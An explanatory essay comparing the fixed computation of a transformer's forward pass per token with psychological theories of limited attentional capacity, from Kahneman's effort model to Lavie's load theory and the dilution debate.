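# Fixed computation per token in transformers and the idea of limited attentional capacity

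## What is fixed when a transformer produces a token?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts the next token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and almost all large language models now descend from it. A transformer runs the same stack of layers for every token it produces, whether the next word is obvious or depends on a hard calculation. People appear to work differently. They fail when a task, or two tasks at once, require more attention than they have, and psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Nilli Lavie explained these failures by a finite pool of processing capacity that demanding tasks use up. Whether anything can overload a transformer depends on what counts as the same work for every token, because part of the work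 is strictly constant and part of it is not.

### One token, from input to prediction

A transformer given the text "The capital of Peru is" predicts the next word at the position of the last word, "is", assuming for simplicity that each word is one token. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass.

The model first looks up "is" in a table that holds one vector, a list of numbers, for every entry in its vocabulary. The length of that vector is the model's width, which is 512 in the basic version of the first transformer and 4,096 in Llama 2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training sets). The vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector for each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes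 the stream as a communication channel. At any point, the stream is the sum of the original vector and everything the layers have added so far, and it does no processing of its own.

Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between positions, and it does so through several attention heads that work in parallel, 32 of them per layer in Llama 2-7B. From the stream at "is", a head computes a query vector q. From every position j up to and including "is", it computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. Loosely, the query encodes what kind of information is relevant here, the key encodes what another position has to offer, and the value is what the head copies over if the two match. The head scores each match by the dot product of query and key and turns the scores into attention weights with the softmax function:

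aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √m) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √m)

Here m is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over all the positions that the head can read. The exponential makes every weight aⱼ positive, and the division makes the weights sum to 1. If the scaled scores for the five tokens are 0, 0, 0, 3 and 0, "Peru" gets a weight of about 0.83 and each of the others about 0.04. The head's output is Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, the average of the values weighted by aⱼ. Another matrix maps the outputs of all the heads back to the full width, and the model adds the result to the stream at "is", which now carries information about Peru.

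The feed-forward block processes each position separately, using the same weights at every position. In the original design, it multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it to four times its width, sets the negative entries to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix that restores the original width. The model again adds the result to the stream. Many later models use three matrices instead of two, but the principle is the same.

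After the last layer, one more matrix multiplication turns the vector at "is" into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and a second softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Ideally, "Lima" gets the highest probability. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and starts the next forward pass.

The next pass can reuse earlier work. A mask stops each position from reading later ones, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, and the software stores them in the key-value cache. According to ACM Queue, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel step and then generates output tokens one at a time. Each new token therefore needs its own pass through the layers, and every layer reads the cache during that pass. The cache holds one key vector and one value vector per token at each layer. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 2-7B,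 this comes to 262,144 numbers per token, or about half a megabyte at 16 bits per number.

### Depth, width and operations

"Computation" can mean work, the total number of operations, or depth, the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. These are standard terms from parallel computing, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses them. Adding processors can get the work done faster, but it cannot reduce the depth.

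The number of layers in a forward pass is constant, and so is the number of times the model can build on its own intermediate results within that pass. In a 32-layer model, the stream at "is" receives 64 additions, two per layer, whatever the length or difficulty of the prompt. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* that a fixed number of layers caps the number of successive steps in a single pass, which puts some problems out of reach of one pass. If depth is instead counted in single additions of two numbers, it grows slightly with the length of the text, because summing n values takes about log₂ n rounds even with unlimited processors. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens adds about seven rounds to each such sum.

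Width is also fixed, and it limits how much the vector at one position can hold at once. Elhage and colleagues compare the dimensions of the residual stream to memory or bandwidth. Depth and width seem nearly interchangeable for average performance. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with the same number of parameters, and one with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the prediction loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. But these losses are averages over ordinary web text, where few words take a long chain of steps to predict, so they are weak evidence about tasks that require many steps.

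The operations come from two sources, the first of which is the weights. In a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so N parameters require about 2N operations. Kaplan and colleagues gave this rule and estimated N as 12 × layers × width². For 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the formula gives 6.4 billion, reasonably close to the nominal seven billion. The number of operations per token from the weights does not depend on the length of the text. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that this number is the same in training, in processing a prompt and in generating output.

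The second source is reading the context, and here length does matter. Consider one head, with keys and values of length m, producing a new token when n tokens are in view:

1. The head takes the dot product of its query with n keys. Each costs m multiplications and about m additions, so the scores cost 2nm operations.
2. It multiplies n values by their attention weights and adds them up, which costs another 2nm.
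3. The lengths m of all the heads in a layer add up to the width d, so a layer costs 4nd.
4. Over L layers the total is 4 × L × n × d.

The softmax adds a negligible amount. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the same factor of 4, whereas Kaplan and colleagues give 2. Most of the disagreement comes from which token the formula describes. The newest token attends to all n positions, but the average token in a text attends to only about half of them, and the derivation in *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-generation model, halves the computation for this reason. The factor of 4 is right for the token that a model is currently producing.

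*Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?* (2023) lists Llama 2-7B with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the values used above. The numbers below are for a dense model of that shape built to accept long texts.

| Tokens of context | Operations for the weights | Operations for attention over the context | Attention's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 billion | 0.5 billion | 4% |
| 10,000 | 14 billion | 5 billion | 27% |
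| 100,000 | 14 billion | 52 billion | 79% |

Attention over the context takes as much computation as applying the model's weights at roughly 27,000 tokens. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the two are equal near 53,000 tokens, so the context can grow longer in larger models before it adds a large share of the computation.

"Fixed computation per token" is thus exact for depth but only approximate for the number of operations. The approximation is good for short texts but gets worse as they grow longer. Producing a token after 100,000 others takes about four and a half times as many operations as producing one after 1,000. This increase depends only on the text's length, not its content, so processing a hundred thousand repetitions of the word "the" takes as many operations as processing a mathematical proof of the same length.

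### What newer models change

A dense model with softmax attention in every layer is an old-fashioned design by late 2026, at least among the largest models with published architectures. Three changes to this design are now widespread.

Mixture-of-experts models replace a layer's single feed-forward block with many and send each token through only a few of them, so the N in 2N becomes the number of active parameters. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters out of 1 trillion. Kimi's model card for the successor, Kimi K3, lists 104 billion out of 2.8 trillion. The weights therefore account for about 208 billion operations per token, while a dense model of the same total size would need 5.6 trillion. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by the newsletter writer genaiassembling, reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro activates 49 billion of 1.6 trillion.

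With sparse attention, each new token attends to only a selection of the earlier ones, which reduces the computation needed to use the context but may leave out something relevant. MiniMax M3, a 2026 release cited in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026), uses sparse attention with a context of a million tokens.

Linear attention compresses the preceding text into a state of fixed size, so the computation per token stops growing with the context, but the model can no longer look up individual earlier tokens. Developers tend to mix it with ordinary softmax attention. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers are linear. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with three linear layers for every softmax layer, and reports that at a million tokens it needs about a quarter of the memory and computation of an all-softmax design. This is consistent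 with the formula above, since attention dominates at that length and only one layer in four still needs more memory and computation as the context grows.

It is hard to give a single figure for how common these changes are. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined 59 model releases from 14 families. They found that mixed layers are increasingly used, but that models have not converged on one design and the strongest open models still look up earlier tokens directly. They chose the releases by hand, so their inventory cannot be used to estimate market shares. More important for the present question, none of the three changes makes depth vary. Yuan and colleagues make this point about mixture-of-experts and sparse attention, and it also holds for linear layers, because their number is fixed too. Kimi's announcement of K3 also mentions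 a new way of passing information between layers, but every token still goes through the same 93 layers.

### No reserve and no depletion

Two properties of this machinery bear directly on the comparison with human attention. One is that the model carries out every operation on trivial input as well. A processor multiplies by a weight that makes no difference to the answer exactly as it multiplies by one that decides it, and a head that finds nothing relevant in the text still hands out attention weights that sum to 1. After "The capital of Peru is", a dense model performs the same 14 billion operations with its weights as it does after a twelve-digit multiplication that ends in an equals sign. A person who finds the multiplication hard can slow down or concentrate. Inside a forward pass there is nothing comparable, because no layers stand idle during easy tokens that a hard token could then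 call in. Inputs can differ in how much of the fixed work contributes to the prediction, and that difference may turn out to be large, but it is a difference in how the model uses a constant amount. (A model can get more computation by writing out intermediate text first, at the price of a further forward pass for each token.)

The other property is that a pass uses nothing up. Producing a token reads the weights without changing them, the residual stream at the new position starts from a fresh lookup in the vocabulary table, and reading a key or a value does not degrade it. The thousandth difficult token in a row gets the same layers, at the same width, as the first, so a transformer does not tire as a reader does. If its answers get worse over a long and demanding text, the cause has to be something other than fatigue. The obvious candidate is the text's growing length, because every softmax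 layer divides its attention over all of it. The cache grows with the text too. At half a megabyte per token, 100,000 tokens take up about 52 gigabytes, nearly four times as much as the model's own weights at the same precision, and the machine running the model can run out of memory.

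## What did Kahneman mean by limited capacity?

Theories of a limited pool of attention concern what a person can do at one moment. They don't set out to explain fatigue, since even well-rested people fail at demanding tasks. *Attention and Effort* (Kahneman, 1973) gave the idea its classic form. It begins with two ways a schoolboy can fail to attend. A boy who reads a detective story during the lesson has plenty of attention but directs it to the wrong thing, while a drowsy boy has less attention to give. Most experiments of the time dealt with the direction of attention. Kahneman wanted to account for its amount as well, and "limited capacity" is his claim about that amount.

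### The bottleneck theories

Psychologists had mostly explained failures of attention by a bottleneck, a stage of processing that can handle only one stimulus or one response at a time. They disagreed about where it lies. Donald Broadbent's filter theory, from the late 1950s, placed it at or just before perceptual analysis. When two messages arrive together, the listener perceives one and briefly holds the other as an unanalyzed echo. In 1963, Deutsch and Deutsch placed it at or just before the choice of a response. On their account, a guest at a loud party takes in the meaning of every conversation within earshot but can respond to only one, whereas on Broadbent's the guest never decodes the other conversations.

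Kahneman thought the evidence counted against both theories. Attending to one message affects how well people perceive another, which should not happen if all meanings get through to the response stage. People can also divide their attention between two messages, though they should not be able to if only one gets past the filter. The difficulty of the task seemed to matter too. For example, a driver who is chatting in city traffic usually stops talking to make a turn and resumes afterwards.

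Earlier researchers tried to measure human capacity in bits per second, as engineers do for a telephone line. Kahneman dismissed their estimates because they varied too much between tasks and between stages of practice. Capacity in his sense therefore has no natural unit, unlike the width of a transformer or the number of operations in a forward pass.

### An input that many activities share

In Kahneman's model, a demanding activity needs two inputs. One is information specific to the activity, such as the sight of the letters when someone recognizes the word "cat". The other is nonspecific, and he calls it effort, capacity or attention, using the three words almost interchangeably. A person can deploy only a limited amount of effort at any time, and all activities that need effort compete for it. Some processing, such as detecting a corner in an image, needs only sensory information and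 no effort, whereas mental arithmetic and silently rehearsing a list are very demanding.

Kahneman drew the model as a diagram of what controls what. Arousal, the body's general level of activation, largely determines how much capacity is available. An allocation policy distributes this capacity among the activities that the person could carry out. Four things influence the policy:

- enduring dispositions, which direct capacity to a sudden movement or to the sound of one's own name
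- momentary intentions, such as listening to the voice in the right earphone
- an evaluation of demands, which seems to ensure that when two activities together need too much, one of them gets finished
- arousal itself, because people allocate attention differently when they are highly aroused.

The evaluation of demands also feeds back to arousal. When current activities need more capacity than they are getting, arousal rises and, up to a point, makes more available.

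In Kahneman's model, an activity can fail because total capacity is too small, because the policy allocates that capacity to other activities, or because the incoming information is too poor, as when a signal is too faint for more attention to help.

### Supply that lags behind demand

Kahneman explained the feedback using the example of an electrical generator. Switching on a toaster adds to the load, and a governor makes the generator burn more fuel to keep the voltage constant. The user decides to make toast but doesn't control how much power the toaster draws. Similarly, a person decides to multiply 83 by 27, but the task determines the effort. Kahneman suggested that nobody can work as hard at remembering four digits for ten seconds as at that multiplication, even to save their life.

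Effort in this sense is a rate. Running a 60-yard dash takes more effort at any instant than walking two miles, although the walk uses more energy in total. Tasks that load short-term memory are demanding largely because stored items decay, and the person has to rehearse them fast enough to keep them.

A good generator meets demand in full until it reaches its maximum. Kahneman's hypothesis about people is different: effort rises with the demands of a task but falls increasingly short of them, well before any maximum. He drew this as a curve that bends away from the line on which supply equals demand, and gave no formula. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a demand of D units calls forth D − D²/32 units of effort, up to a ceiling of 8 units at a demand of 16. Two tasks demand 4 units each:

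- Alone, each task gets 3.5 units and falls short by 0.5.
- Together they demand 8 units and get 6, so they fall short by 2, which is twice the sum of their separate shortfalls.

Both tasks can suffer when combined, even though the person could still exert another 2 units of effort. Kahneman concluded that a constant limit on capacity cannot explain interference, because interference also occurs when people are working well below their maximum. He expected little or no interference at very low loads, where the curve is nearly straight.

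Even a person with no task spends some effort monitoring the surroundings. Kahneman called this spare capacity. It shrinks as the main task becomes more demanding, because attention moves from the surroundings to the task.

Errors alone do not show that a person has run out of capacity. Kahneman pointed out that people make errors on moderately difficult tasks and then exert more effort when the task gets harder. This contradicts some psychologists' assumption that a motivated person who makes errors must already be using all available capacity, since otherwise they would use more of it to avoid the errors.

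### Pupils, payments and probes

The main evidence for variable effort came from measurements of the pupil. Eckhard Hess and James Polt reported in 1964 that the pupil dilates as people solve arithmetic problems, and that it dilates more for harder ones. Two years later, Kahneman and Jackson Beatty found that it widens with each additional digit a person has to remember. *Pupillometry*, a review written about fifty years after these studies, still describes pupil size as a successful estimate of the intensity of mental activity.

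In 1968, Kahneman, Peavler and Onuska tested whether people can raise their effort at will. Participants did an easy task and a relatively difficult one, and on each trial they could gain or lose either two cents or ten. The higher stake had a marginal effect on pupil size in the easy task and none in the difficult one, while difficulty had a large effect. Kahneman called the study far from conclusive, and an extra eight cents is a modest incentive. If the result holds, people have much more control over which task they do than over how much effort they put into it.

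Kahneman and colleagues also used probe signals to measure spare capacity. Participants heard four digits, such as 3916, paused for a second and then answered with each digit increased by one, 4027. Meanwhile they watched a stream of letters for a K, or identified a single letter that appeared briefly. They earned money for the letters only if they got the digits right, which made the digits the primary task. The researchers treated missed letters as a measure of how little spare capacity was left at that moment.

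The misses rose and fell with pupil size, though the pupil lagged slightly. A 10 percent drop in the detection of a K corresponded to an increase of about 0.2 millimeters in pupil diameter. The misses also occurred when participants looked through an artificial pupil of fixed size, so the dilation did not cause them. Participants missed many letters in the pause, when they were neither listening nor speaking, so the interference cannot have come from either activity.

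This is good evidence that something central was occupied, but weaker evidence for a divisible pool, because adding ones during the pause could also have kept a central bottleneck busy. *Dual-task interference in simple tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviewed capacity sharing, bottlenecks and cross talk between tasks as rival explanations, and its conclusions challenged both the idea of attentional resources and the use of reaction times to probes. Kahneman had already seen part of the difficulty. In a study by Michael Posner and Stephen Boies, people who were about to compare two letters responded slowly to a tone even when they had little to do but wait for the second letter. Kahneman suspected a conflict between the hand that was ready to answer and the hand that had to respond to the tone. He advised measuring load by at least two methods that would not interfere with the main task in the same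 way.

Bruya and Tang (2018) raise a more basic objection in *Is Attention Really Effort?*, arguing that Kahneman never clearly defines effort. Neville Moray had made the same complaint in a 1974 review of Kahneman's book. Bruya and Tang take Kahneman to mean an increase in the brain's metabolic activity beyond some threshold, and they dispute that this is the same thing as attention. They cite research connecting pupil size to a brain system that adjusts how sensitive and responsive neurons are. On this reading, a wide pupil indicates that the brain is preparing to use resources, not that it is already using them. They also cite studies in which people sustained attention during meditation while their bodies showed signs of relaxation.

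The metabolic definition is Bruya and Tang's own reconstruction, and the model could work with any quantity that tasks share. But the objection weakens the model's best protection against circularity. If pupil size does not measure effort, the main remaining evidence that two tasks demanded too much is that they interfered with each other, which is what the demand was supposed to explain.

### When two tasks need the same mechanism

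Kahneman thought that competition for effort explains only some of the interference between tasks. He distinguished capacity interference, which depends on the tasks' total demand, from structural interference, which arises because both tasks need the same mechanism of perception or response.

Lee Brooks demonstrated structural interference in 1968. Participants memorized a line diagram and then went around its corners in their minds, answering "yes" for corners at the extreme top or bottom and "no" for the others. They found it much harder to answer by pointing to printed words than by speaking or by tapping with one hand or the other. When they instead went through a memorized sentence and judged whether each word was a noun, speaking was by far the hardest way to answer. Because the order reversed with the material, the results can't be explained by pointing simply taking more effort than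 speaking. Pointing needs vision, which also seems to support the mental image of the diagram, and speaking interferes with silently repeating the sentence.

Alan Allport and colleagues went further in 1972 and proposed that all interference might be structural. They compared the mind to a set of special-purpose computers running in parallel, and showed that experienced pianists could sight-read unfamiliar music while repeating speech they heard, with little loss in either task. Kahneman replied with evidence that interference depends on how difficult the tasks are. In an experiment by Steven Keele, participants switched off a series of lights while counting backwards by one, three or seven. Combining the tasks saved time when both were easy but was markedly inefficient when both were hard. Lloyd Peterson had found that people can solve anagrams while counting aloud quickly, although both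 tasks are verbal, and that interference depended mainly on complexity.

Kahneman therefore kept both kinds of interference and wrote of the structural and capacity models that "neither model is adequate alone". He combined them in one inequality:

demand of two tasks together ≥ sum of their separate demands

Any excess on the left measures structural interference. Even without an excess, there is some capacity interference because supply lags behind demand. In the illustration above, two tasks that both need vision might together demand 10 units instead of 8, which would increase the shortfall from 2 units to about 3.1.

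### From one pool to several

Later psychologists usually spoke of resources. Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow used the word in 1975 for processing effort, memory capacity and communication channels, and they asked when more of these would help. *Time Sharing*, a Hanover College teaching slide, gives their definition that performance is resource-limited if paying more attention would improve it and data-limited if the quality of the information holds it back. Picking a conversation out of a noisy room may be resource-limited, while reading a number plate from too far away is data-limited. Smith (2003), in *Course Handout*, quotes Norman and Bobrow's rule that most tasks are resource-limited until "all the processing that can be done has been done" and data-limited after that.

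The distinction also applies to machines. A language model that gives the wrong date for an obscure battle may never have learned the date, in which case more computation on the same input would not help. To show that too little processing caused an error, one has to show that more processing would have prevented it.

Navon and Gopher (1977), in *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, borrowed the mathematics of production from economics. They compared a person doing two tasks to a farmer who divides land, labor and water between corn and rice. The demand of a task, in their definition, is the amount of resources needed to reach an intended level of performance, so the same task demands more from someone who aims higher. They then set

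supply = min(demand, limit on available resources)

Under a fixed limit of 8 units, unlike under Kahneman's curve, two tasks that demand 4 each would both get everything they need, and they would interfere only when their joint demand exceeded 8. Beyond that point, doing better at one task means doing worse at the other. Navon and Gopher plotted the best achievable combinations of performance on the two tasks as a curve called the performance operating characteristic. Its slope shows how much performance on one task is lost for a given gain on the other.

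They also doubted that there is only one limit. They proposed that people have several mechanisms, each with its own capacity, and that two tasks conflict to the extent that they need the same mechanisms, just as the farmer's crops may compete for water while there is plenty of land. If so, no single number can express a person's capacity or a task's load. Navon later questioned the whole concept of resources.

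Christopher Wickens tried to identify the separate pools. *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), his retrospective on this work, credits Kahneman's book as an inspiration and notes that Moray had proposed a general pool in 1967. Wickens compared more than 50 studies to find when making one of two simultaneous tasks harder does not worsen performance on the other. He arrived at three divisions: perceiving or thinking versus responding, spatial versus verbal material, and seeing versus hearing. He later added a fourth, between the focal vision used for reading and the ambient vision used to keep a car in its lane.

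A simple version of his model predicts interference on a scale from 0 to 8. Each task gets 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult, and the pair gets up to 4 more points for overlap on the four divisions. Reading a message while driving may be as difficult as hearing it, but reading scores higher because it competes with driving for vision.

Wickens and William Horrey tested a slightly modified version of the model on data from a driving simulator. Three levels of road difficulty and three ways of presenting a second task gave nine conditions. The model accounted for 98% of the variation in drivers' responses to hazards and 92% of the variation in their performance on the second task. It predicted lane keeping poorly, which Wickens attributes to drivers protecting that task and to the model's lack of ambient vision. The fit is encouraging, but nine conditions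 are not a severe test. David Boles's rival version has 17 resources, and a theory is hard to refute when researchers can add another resource whenever a prediction fails.

### What a system needs for the model to apply

None of these theories depends on neurons as such. A machine could have a pool in the same sense if it met four conditions:

1. **A common supply.** Different tasks draw on the same general-purpose quantity. If each task has a mechanism of its own, they cannot compete for capacity, and if they clash over one particular mechanism, the interference is structural.
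2. **Rivalry.** What one task uses, another cannot use at the same time. Two people can read the same sign without leaving less of it for each other, so a sign is shared but not rivalrous.
3. **Allocation.** Something divides the supply between tasks, and the division can change. In the digit experiments, changing the payments changed which task suffered.
4. **Demand that outruns supply.** Beyond some level of difficulty, tasks need more than they get, and performance falls for that reason rather than for lack of information. For Kahneman this begins gradually, and in Navon and Gopher's formula it begins at the limit.

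In Kahneman's model, the supply of capacity also rises with arousal. A person's pupils can widen within a second of a hard question, and on Kahneman's account available capacity rises as well. A forward pass has no counterpart to this, because a transformer has no idle layers to use. Navon and Gopher's formula does not quite fit either, since it lets supply fall when a task is easy. If there is a pool inside a forward pass, its size does not change with demand, and Kahneman considered a theory with a constant limit inadequate for people.

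## What does Lavie's load theory predict about distraction?

Nilli Lavie and Yehoshua Tsal proposed load theory in 1994, and Lavie tested it in 1995. The theory explains distraction by assuming the kind of constant limit on attention that Kahneman rejected. It is best known for predicting that people are easier to distract when their task is easy.

Lavie and Tsal wanted to settle the dispute about whether the bottleneck comes before or after people identify what they perceive. Broadbent put it before, a position called early selection, and Deutsch and Deutsch put it after, which is called late selection. Kahneman and Anne Treisman had noticed that the evidence for early selection came mostly from crowded displays, and the evidence for late selection mostly from displays with little more than a target and a distractor.

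Lavie and Tsal concluded that both camps could be right about their own displays. Perception has a limited capacity, and it processes whatever is there until that capacity is used up. People can put the relevant items first, but they can't leave the rest of their capacity idle. Lavie, Ro and Russell (2003) write in *The Role of Perceptual Load in Processing Distractor Faces* that it "spills over" to irrelevant items. The theory therefore predicts that people will process distractors during an easy task but not during one that uses up their perceptual capacity.

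Suppose someone can perceive five letters at once. A task with one relevant letter leaves room for four more, so the person also perceives a distractor, while a task with six leaves no room. The perceptual load of a task is the share of capacity that its relevant items take up. Unlike effort in Kahneman's model, this capacity stays fully in use when the task is easy, which makes it more like the fixed computation of a forward pass.

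### The letter experiments

Most tests of the theory use a version of the same task. Participants search a display for a target letter, say X or N, and press one key for X and another for N as quickly as they can. A distractor letter, which they have been told to ignore, appears off to the side. If the target is X and the distractor is N, the distractor corresponds to the wrong key. Researchers compare reaction times on such trials with those on trials where the distractor does not conflict with the target. The difference, called distractor interference, indicates how far participants processed the distractor.

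In the first of Lavie's 1995 experiments, the target appeared either alone or among other letters, and a distractor interfered only when the target was alone. Johnson, McGrath and McNeil later measured this kind of effect. When O's surrounded the target, which made it easy to find, the average reaction time was 584 milliseconds and the interference was 65 milliseconds. When the surrounding letters resembled the target, the average reaction time rose to 775 milliseconds, but the interference fell to 11.

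Lavie's other two experiments varied the task but kept the displays the same, which makes their results more informative than the first experiment's. In one, participants had to respond only if a figure was red in the easy task, and only if it was a red square in the hard task. The other compared easy detection with a difficult discrimination. The distractor interfered only during the easy tasks.

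Lavie and Cox (1997), in *On the Efficiency of Visual Selective Attention*, looked for the point at which capacity runs out. They varied the number of similar letters in the search and found that interference persisted with up to four relevant items but was gone at six. Lavie, Ro and Russell point out that other research also puts the limit at about five objects.

Making a task harder doesn't by itself reduce distractor interference. Lavie and Jan de Fockert made the target so faint that people could barely see it. Responses became slower and less accurate, but interference did not decrease. However, the distractor may have stood out more because only the target was faint. To address this, Yeshurun and Marciano (2013), in *Degraded stimulus visibility and the effects of perceptual load on distractor interference*, degraded both the target and the distractor by lowering the contrast or shortening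 the exposure. Interference persisted in all four of their experiments. In Norman and Bobrow's terms, a faint letter makes the task data-limited.

Load also affects what people notice. Macdonald and Lavie asked participants to report a small gray shape that sometimes appeared during the letter search. They detected it 90% of the time under low load and 37% under high load. Cartwright-Finch and Lavie briefly showed people a cross and asked either which arm was green or which was slightly longer. On the last trial a small black square also appeared, and 40 to 50% fewer people noticed it when they were comparing lengths. Rees, Frith and Lavie found a similar effect using brain imaging. People judged words against a moving background they were supposed to ignore. Brain areas that process motion responded much less to the background when people had to count a word's syllables than when they only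 had to check whether it was in capitals.

### Load on memory has the opposite effect

*Load Theory of Selective Attention and Cognitive Control* (Lavie, Hirst and colleagues, 2004) extended the theory to tasks that occupy working memory, the short-term store for information in use. In a typical experiment of this kind, participants memorize some digits, search for a letter while remembering them, and then answer a question about the digits. Distractors interfered more when memory load was higher and when participants had to coordinate two tasks.

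Load theory explains this with a second stage of selection. During an easy search, people perceive the distractor and need cognitive control to keep it from influencing their response. Remembering digits uses some of that control, so the distractor influences their response more.

"Load" therefore refers to two quantities, which are predicted to have opposite effects on distraction. Tiny print should make a proofreader less likely to notice a muted television across the room, but having to remember a phone number while reading should make the television more distracting.

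Even this division proved too simple. Rose and colleagues found in 2005 that a demanding memory task reduced the processing of irrelevant pictures. Konstantinou and Lavie later proposed that the effect of memory load depends on what people have to remember. In their experiment, keeping a set of colored squares in mind made people worse at detecting a shape at the edge of the display, as perceptual load does, whereas remembering the order of some digits made them better at it. The distinction is plausible, since remembering colors probably uses some of the same processes as seeing them. But it requires researchers to say in advance which kind of load a task imposes, because otherwise they can explain a change in either direction.

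### The dilution objection

Tsal later became one of the theory's main critics. Adding letters to a display makes the search harder, but it also surrounds the distractor with other letters. Tsal and Hanna Benoni argued in 2010 that the presence of these letters weakens the distractor's effect, a process they called dilution, and that this happens whether or not capacity runs out.

Kahneman and Chajczyk had found a similar effect in 1983. People named the color of a bar while trying to ignore a color word nearby. Adding another irrelevant word that did not name a color roughly halved the interference.

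To separate load from dilution, Tsal and Benoni needed a display with many letters and an easy task. In one version, later modeled in *Modeling the Effects of Perceptual Load* (Neokleous, Shimi and Avraamides, 2016), participants looked for a red letter among three green ones, or the reverse, with a larger white distractor beside the group. They responded as quickly as when the target appeared alone, so the task was evidently easy. Interference from the distractor disappeared, although load theory seems to predict plenty of it when a search leaves capacity to spare.

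Lavie and Torralbo replied that spillover is involuntary, so the spare capacity also reaches the neutral letters. On their account, people process these letters, but this doesn't show up in reaction times because a neutral letter doesn't prompt the wrong key press. When Lavie and Torralbo replaced the neutral letters with ones that did, interference returned. This defense is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to tell apart from its rival. If neutral letters absorb spare capacity, both accounts predict that adding more of them will weaken a distractor's effect even when the task is easy.

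Wilson, Muroi and MacLeod (2011) designed a better test in *Dilution, Not Load, Affects Distractor Processing*. Thirty-two students saw a ring of six plus signs. Either two or all six were white, and the target could appear only at a white one. After a short pause, two or six letters appeared on the ring for a tenth of a second, with a distractor in the center. The number of white signs determined how many places were relevant, and the number of letters determined how much dilution was possible.

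Adding four letters slowed responses by 111 milliseconds when the letters were in relevant places but by only 21 when they were in irrelevant ones, so searching more places was more demanding. Adding letters reduced distractor interference in both cases, but having more places to search increased it, which is the opposite of what load theory predicts. In their own experiments, Benoni and Tsal also found that a harder task led to more interference once they controlled for dilution.

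A study of brain-damaged patients also favors dilution. Mevorach, Tsal and Humphreys (2014), in *Low level perceptual, not attentional, processes modulate distractor interference*, tested patients with neglect, who tend not to attend to one side of space. The researchers put the extra letters on that side. The letters still reduced interference from a distractor on the other side, which is hard to explain if they work by using up attention.

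Dilution doesn't necessarily rule out a limited capacity, however. Wilson and colleagues list three explanations of Kahneman and Chajczyk's result without choosing between them. People may process only one irrelevant word on each trial, so the color word interferes on half of the trials. They may divide a limited capacity between the two words. Or the features of the words may get mixed up early in perception, which degrades both. Wilson and colleagues take all three to operate at a stage with limited capacity, so their own account places dilution there.

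### Is the concept of load circular?

Perceptual load has no unit of measurement. Benoni and Tsal (2013) argue in *Conceptual and methodological concerns in the theory of perceptual load* that researchers sometimes identify high load by the absence of interference, which is what high load is supposed to explain.

They give two examples. Lavie and Cox found that going from one relevant letter to four slowed people's responses but did not reduce interference, and concluded that four letters were still within capacity. Lavie and Robertson found that adding a letter to a search task did not slow patients with neglect but reduced interference by almost 200 milliseconds, and concluded that the added letter had produced high load. Either conclusion could be right. But if response times don't reliably show whether load is high, it is hard to see what result would count against the theory.

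The first example is less damaging than it looks, because a theory with a threshold should predict no change below it, and other research had already suggested a threshold of about five. The second example has no such independent support.

Faces raise the same problem. Lavie, Ro and Russell asked people to find a name among one to six strings of letters and decide whether it belonged to a politician or a pop star. A famous face appeared to one side as a distractor. Each additional string slowed people by about 79 milliseconds, but the face interfered just as much with six strings as with one, and a further experiment with eight strings gave the same result. When the names were of fruits and musical instruments, pictures of those objects stopped interfering at six strings. The researchers inferred that faces are special and may have a capacity of their own. Benoni and Tsal object that the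 result could equally be evidence against load theory.

If faces have a separate capacity, however, a task involving many faces should shut out a distracting face. Thoma and Lavie later confirmed this new prediction when they found that load from faces eliminated distraction by faces but load from other objects did not. This answers the charge of circularity in this case, but it also replaces the single pool of capacity with several, as Navon and Gopher had done. Expertise is a further complication, because musical instruments still distract trained musicians under high load.

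Studies that combine vision and hearing don't consistently support a single pool of capacity either. Macdonald and Lavie found that people often fail to hear a tone during a demanding visual task, which suggests that the two senses share capacity. But Jacoby, Hall and Mattingley found that visual load weakened the brain's response to an irrelevant checkerboard, while auditory load strengthened it.

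Benoni and Tsal also criticize the experiments with identical displays, whose results dilution can't explain. Looking for a red square rather than anything red means keeping two features in mind, so the harder task also increases memory load. But Lavie's theory predicts that a load on cognitive control increases distraction, so the extra memory load should have worked against the reduction in distraction that Lavie found. The objection is stronger if the task loads visual memory, which seems to act like perceptual load.

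### Later tests

Several experiments suggest that the effect of load depends heavily on what people expect, although a fixed capacity that overflows automatically should do so regardless of expectations. In 2004, Theeuwes, Kramer and Belopolsky mixed easy and hard displays at random instead of presenting them in separate blocks, and the load effect disappeared. Eayrs and colleagues (2024) told participants before each trial how hard it would be. High load reduced interference only when people expected a hard trial and had just completed one.

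Small changes in procedure can reverse the effect of load on distraction. Lleras, Chu and Buetti repeated a well-known experiment in which cartoon characters served as distractors, and got the original result under the original conditions. When they showed distractors on 33% of trials instead of 20%, or left the display on for 200 milliseconds instead of 100, high load increased distraction.

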